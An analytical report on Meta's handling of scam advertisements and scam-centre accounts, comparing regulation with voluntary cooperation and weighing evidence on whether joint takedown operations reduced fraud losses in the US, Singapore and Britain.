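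**The European Union's Digital Services Act** requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. By the end of 2025 the European Commission had formally asked Meta how it handled scam advertisements. A spokesman said there were "doubts about compliance", which is not yet a finding that Meta broke the law. In November 2025 EU negotiators also agreed on payment rules that would make platforms compensate banks for refunding victims of frauds that the platforms knew about and failed to remove. The agreement still needed formal adoption.

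Meta has tried to delay such laws. In Japan, staff worked out which words regulators were searching for in Meta's public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and removed the scams they found. One aim was to make scams "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. But Meta concentrated on the searches regulators were likely to make, so the results no longer fairly represented the advertisements on its platforms as a whole. Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared, and Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including Thailand.

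### Voluntary cooperation or legal duties

Voluntary cooperation crosses borders easily and is fast, whereas a regulator may need months to bring a case. Meta has also drawn in other companies, signing an anti-scam accord in March 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others. US officials credited Meta with the information that started the October operation. Companies may become less open if they face liability for the fraud they find. The 10.1 percent estimate, which Meta says it produced to check its plans for fighting scams, is now evidence against it in court.

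Supporters of legal duties can reply that voluntary action tends to stop when it becomes expensive. Meta loses little revenue by disabling scam-centre accounts but a lot by rejecting advertisers. The company cut the share of banned Chinese advertising by half and then disbanded the team responsible. It also cancelled a plan for universal verification. A law requiring identity checks would not punish Meta for studying fraud, since the duty would apply whatever its researchers found.

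Taiwan is the best evidence that legal duties can work. Meta verified its advertisers there once the threatened fines exceeded its profits. According to its own documents, it could do the same in any country in less than six weeks.

Meta responds that verification catches only some scammers. According to its documents, when Taiwan blocked unverified advertisers, Meta's systems showed more of their advertisements in other countries, and staff recognised that the harm would move too. A national law may therefore protect its own citizens partly by shifting harm to people elsewhere. But this is also a reason for more countries to adopt the same rule, as Meta's staff saw when they wrote that verification would have to be "enforced globally".

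Thailand and Singapore already use both legal duties and voluntary cooperation. The case for a legal duty is strongest for paid advertising, where Meta's income conflicts with its users' safety and a tested remedy exists. It is less clear what a law should require for private messages, because an identity check on advertisers would not stop a worker in a scam compound from opening a free account and writing to a stranger.

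## Whether the operations reduced fraud

Meta and the police have measured their joint operations by how many accounts they disabled, how many people they arrested and how much cryptocurrency they froze. These totals do not measure how much less money the scammers took afterwards.

### The March removals and Meta's usual rate

Meta removed about 12 million scam-centre accounts from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the first half of 2025, or roughly 66,000 a day. At that rate, the 150,000 accounts it disabled in March 2026 equal a little over two days of removals.

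The comparison is rough, because Meta has not said which apps the March accounts were on. If they were all on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta removed about 30,000 scam-centre accounts a day in 2025, they equal five days of removals instead of two. The two totals may also cover different kinds of accounts, since the March total includes accounts "supporting" scam networks, while Meta describes the 12 million only as "associated with" scam centres. Meta may also have been removing accounts faster or slower in March 2026 than a year earlier.

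Accounts that Meta finds through police leads could be worth far more to a syndicate than the average account, because they are more likely to be in use. Meta has not published how many of the March accounts scammers were using to talk to victims who were about to pay. Operation Level Up, which warns people who are being defrauded, saves about $63,000 per person, based on its official estimate. At that rate, the March operation would have saved about $95 million if 1 percent of the accounts, or 1,500, were being used this way and the victims then kept their money. If only 15 were, it would have saved less than $1 million.

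### What victims reported losing

Americans reported losing $8.65 billion to investment fraud in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2023, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The Justice Department's statement on the IRS website gives separate totals for cryptocurrency investment fraud, which accounts for most of these losses.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
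|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud losses | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud losses | $3.96 billion | $5.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Investment fraud complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
| Average loss per investment complaint | $115,000 | $137,000 | $119,000 |

In 2025 investment complaints rose by 52 percent, while the average loss fell by 14 percent. Scammers may have reached more people who had less money, or people with smaller losses may have become more willing to report them. Total losses grew more slowly than in 2024, but the joint operations can hardly be the reason, since the first took place in mid-December 2025. The FBI's annual figures for 2026 will not come out until 2027.

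People in Singapore lost S$410.6 million to scams of all kinds in the first half of 2026, 17.9 percent less than a year earlier, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). But losses had started falling before the joint operations, from S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

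The latest fall may also shrink as the police revise their figures. ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, a drop of 12.6 percent. The police later raised that figure to S$500.2 million, which reduced the drop to 4.3 percent. The first published figures for each year show a fall of 10 percent in early 2026, rather than 18 percent.

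The scams most closely linked to compounds declined at different rates. In Singapore, losses to investment scams fell by 5.1 percent, to S$169.8 million, while losses to scammers posing as officials fell by 31.7 percent, to S$90.8 million. The Singapore Police Force attributes the overall improvement to several domestic measures. It had ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation, and it disrupted 47,500 mobile lines and 52,200 malicious websites in six months.

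In Britain, losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which scammers persuade people to make the bank transfer themselves, rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to the banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026). The part lost to investment fraud rose 40 percent, to £221.5 million. Total losses in the first half of the year were already 12 percent higher than a year earlier, according to UK Finance (2025). Early figures for 2026 from Open Banking (2026) cover only payments that customers start through apps connected to their bank accounts. The value of fraud in these payments fell slightly in the first quarter but stayed above the previous year's level.

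Scam centres target people in the United States, Britain and Singapore, but in 2025 losses rose in the first two countries and fell in Singapore. Conditions in each country, such as how well its banks and platforms block scams, probably explain the difference more than the Bangkok operations, which began only that December.

### Why no trend can be credited to one operation

The Justice Department believes the reported totals significantly understate real losses, because many victims never go to the police. Some are ashamed, and others, like most of the people Operation Level Up warned, do not know they are being defrauded.

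Under-reporting distorts the trend in losses mainly when the share of victims who report changes. If that share rose from 10 percent to 15 percent in a year, reported losses would rise by half even if scammers took the same amount. A police operation can raise the share, since people may file a complaint after an officer warns them or after they see the case on the news.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether the operations reduced fraud. An investment scam can last for months, so a victim who loses money in April may have met the scammer the previous autumn. In the months around the March operation, thousands of workers were also leaving Cambodia's compounds, China was holding Chen Zhi, and American prosecutors were freezing hundreds of millions of dollars. Any of these events could have changed how much people lost.

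The effect of a single week would be hard to detect even without these complications. The $95 million in the generous example above is about five days of American losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and those losses grew by $1.4 billion between 2024 and 2025.

### What happened after earlier takedowns

Researchers have studied takedowns of other online crimes, where they can observe the criminal activity directly without waiting for victims to report it. The best evidence concerns "booters", websites that flood a chosen computer or site with traffic until it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month.

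On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then in business. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared weekly attack counts from four sources with the numbers expected from earlier trends and the time of year. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, then recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the fall.

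Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but the replacement sites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the originals. The seizures did lasting damage to the businesses police targeted, but smaller booters opened and the number of attacks recovered.

Police seized another 13 domains in May 2023. All 11 affected booters returned, and attacks did not clearly fall. Nine of the booters had lost domains in the first wave, and their operators had become faster at setting up new ones. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, or that it takes more waves to disperse the rest. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which used five months of internet traffic, found that the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018 also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

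Illegal markets have recovered even faster. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used 133 million bitcoin transactions to study 24 closures of hidden websites that sold drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods. Police raids caused nine of the closures, and in another 12 the owners vanished with their users' money. Total trade across all the markets took an average of nine days to recover, with a median of three. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on other markets had reached 85 percent of the number expected without the closure.

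A drug buyer whose market closes looks for another one, but a fraud victim who loses contact with a false friend does not look for another scammer. The syndicate has to win somebody's trust from the beginning, so its income may take longer to recover than a drug market's sales. But its ability to contact people may recover sooner than a booter's, because a scammer needs only a new account and a list of strangers, while a booter needs its customers to find the new address.

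If scam accounts recovered in six weeks, as booter (DDoS-for-hire) services did, the syndicates would have replaced the accounts removed in March by late April, about a month before the next joint week in Washington.

### Where the scam centres and their suppliers went

Enforcement can displace crime, meaning that it moves to another place, platform or method instead of ending. There is plenty of evidence that raids on compounds displaced scammers, but much less about what scammers did after losing accounts.

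Sri Lanka is the clearest recent case of scam networks moving after a crackdown. Officials there said in May 2026 that networks forced out of Southeast Asia had moved to new bases, according to The Star's *Crackdown in South-East Asia pushes scam networks to Sri Lanka* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *Scam groups shift from Southeast Asia to Sri Lanka, over 1,000 held* reports that the Chinese embassy in Colombo also linked the increase there to enforcement in Cambodia, Myanmar and the United Arab Emirates. Investigators cited in The Star's *Sri Lanka emerging as a new base for Asia’s scam networks* (2026) suggested that some of the new workers may have escaped from compounds elsewhere and returned to scamming because they could find little other work.

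Arrests can also rise because police are looking harder, and not every new centre has moved from somewhere else. According to Dawn, the UN warned in April 2025, eight months before the first joint operation, that the syndicates were expanding into Africa and South America. A syndicate that opens a centre abroad may keep its old compound.

Other scammers moved only a short distance. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) reports that a worker at KK Park said after the raid that the company running her operation had already rented a building in nearby Myawaddy. In August 2026, Mechelle Moore, who runs an anti-trafficking charity on the Thai border, could see new compounds being built on the Myanmar side, while others were appearing further inland. *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many operators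 in Cambodia closed in January to wait out the crackdown and released their staff or sent them elsewhere. It argues that periodic crackdowns will not work unless governments also disrupt the industry's finances and technology.

Syndicates that move still have to find a building, pay for new protection and replace the workers who escaped, and they defraud fewer people in the meantime. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that operators also respond to pressure by splitting into smaller groups, which does not necessarily reduce fraud. According to Scherling, one former compound worker told AP that AI tools let him target about 50,000 people in a month.

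Displacement is best documented among the syndicates' suppliers. Huione Guarantee was a network of Telegram channels where merchants sold stolen data, scam websites and money-laundering services. It was part of the Cambodian group that the US Treasury accuses of laundering scam proceeds, and had handled at least $31 billion when Telegram banned its channels in May 2025. The merchants moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a stake. By late June, payments into Tudou matched Huione's earlier volume, according to research by the blockchain analysts Elliptic, reported in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

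Tudou closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police, and a third market, Xinbi, became the largest. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* puts Xinbi's trade at $35 million a day. Tudou handled $14.6 billion after Huione closed, or about $60 million a day if Tudou closed in January. Tudou's closure may therefore have reduced the trade, though some merchants could have moved to smaller markets.

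In Singapore, scam cases that began on the large online services it regulates most closely, including Meta's, fell by 14.1 percent in the first half of 2026. Scam cases overall fell by 14.4 percent, so there is no sign of a general move to less regulated services. This comparison would not show a move from one regulated service to another.

### The case for arrests, lost connections and shared intelligence

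Participants in the joint operations argue that some of their work disrupts scammers for longer than removing accounts does. "If you arrest a person, they're not going to conduct a campaign tomorrow," Michael Sweeney of Silent Push told Starks. He made the same point about cutting a compound's internet connection.

An arrest stops the person arrested, but whether it reduces fraud depends on how easily the syndicate can replace them. The 21 people arrested in March are few compared with a workforce of perhaps 300,000.

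India provides a longer test of whether arrests reduce fraud. Since 2022 the FBI has worked with Indian police against call centres whose staff pose as technical support or government officials. Indian police can raid these sites themselves, whereas Thai police cannot raid compounds in Cambodia. By the end of 2025 the FBI and Indian police had carried out 27 joint operations and made more than 475 arrests. American losses to these two types of scam nevertheless rose from $1.3 billion in 2023 to $2.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. Losses might have grown faster without the arrests, and some of the callers work outside India.

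The evidence on cutting the compounds' connections is mixed. Thailand cut power and internet to the Myawaddy compounds in early 2025, but the outages were brief. The syndicates have fewer alternatives now that SpaceX has switched off thousands of Starlink terminals. In December 2026, Silent Push reported a 46 percent fall in active addresses, but the fall is too recent to show how long the effect will last.

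The effect of shared intelligence is even harder to assess, because a link that investigators find in Bangkok may lead to an arrest a year later, which the week's results would not include. The booter study offers some evidence that police pressure can have lasting effects. By 2023, users of a large hacking forum thought arrest more likely than they had five years earlier, and some booter operators had left the business. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) describes the aim as making sure "the market never feels stable again", rather than destroying it in one strike. Repeated joint weeks could also destabilise scam centres, though nobody has yet shown that they have.

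Freezing money affects losses more directly, but no one reported doing this in the March operation. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre froze S$97.7 million in the accounts and wallets of scammers and money mules, equal to almost a quarter of the losses reported in that period. This stopped the scammers from spending the money, though victims had not necessarily got it back.

### How to measure the effect

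Meta and its partners could measure the effect of their operations by counting how many targeted scam networks, rather than accounts, are active again after 30 and 90 days, and comparing them with networks they left alone.

Suppose Meta had identified 200 networks and chose 100 of them at random to remove first. The numbers here are invented.

| | Active after 30 days | Active after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
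| 100 networks removed | 40 | 75 |
| 100 networks left alone | 90 | 80 |

After 90 days, 25 of the removed networks are inactive, but so are 20 of the networks that Meta left alone, perhaps because their operators moved on to another scam. The removals therefore explain only about five of the 25 closures, and a difference of five could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The difference of 50 after 30 days is far too large to be explained by chance. In this example, the operation interrupted many networks for some weeks but closed few or none permanently.

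Random selection matters because investigators might otherwise remove the easiest or most dangerous networks first, and those could recover faster or slower than the rest.

The test would leave known scammers free to defraud people for three months. Meta could reduce the harm by removing the most urgent cases before the draw and warning people who were talking to the remaining networks. It could also limit the delay to 30 days, but its estimate of the 90-day effect would then be less reliable, because it would have to use similar networks that it happened to find later. Investigators cannot remove every network on the same day anyway, so for some networks the test would change only the order of removal.

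Meta could not count every network that resumed activity by itself, because a network that disappears from Facebook may be active on Telegram. Other messaging companies could look for the same operators, Silent Push could check for new websites, and blockchain analysts could follow payments to the network's wallets. The people deciding whether a network was active again should not know which group it belonged to.

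The partners would also need to add up the payments reaching both the networks Meta removed and those it left alone. If workers from a removed network joined one of the others, that network would take more money, and comparing the two groups would make the operation look more effective than it was. If the removed networks took less but the total stayed the same, the operation would have moved the fraud without reducing it.
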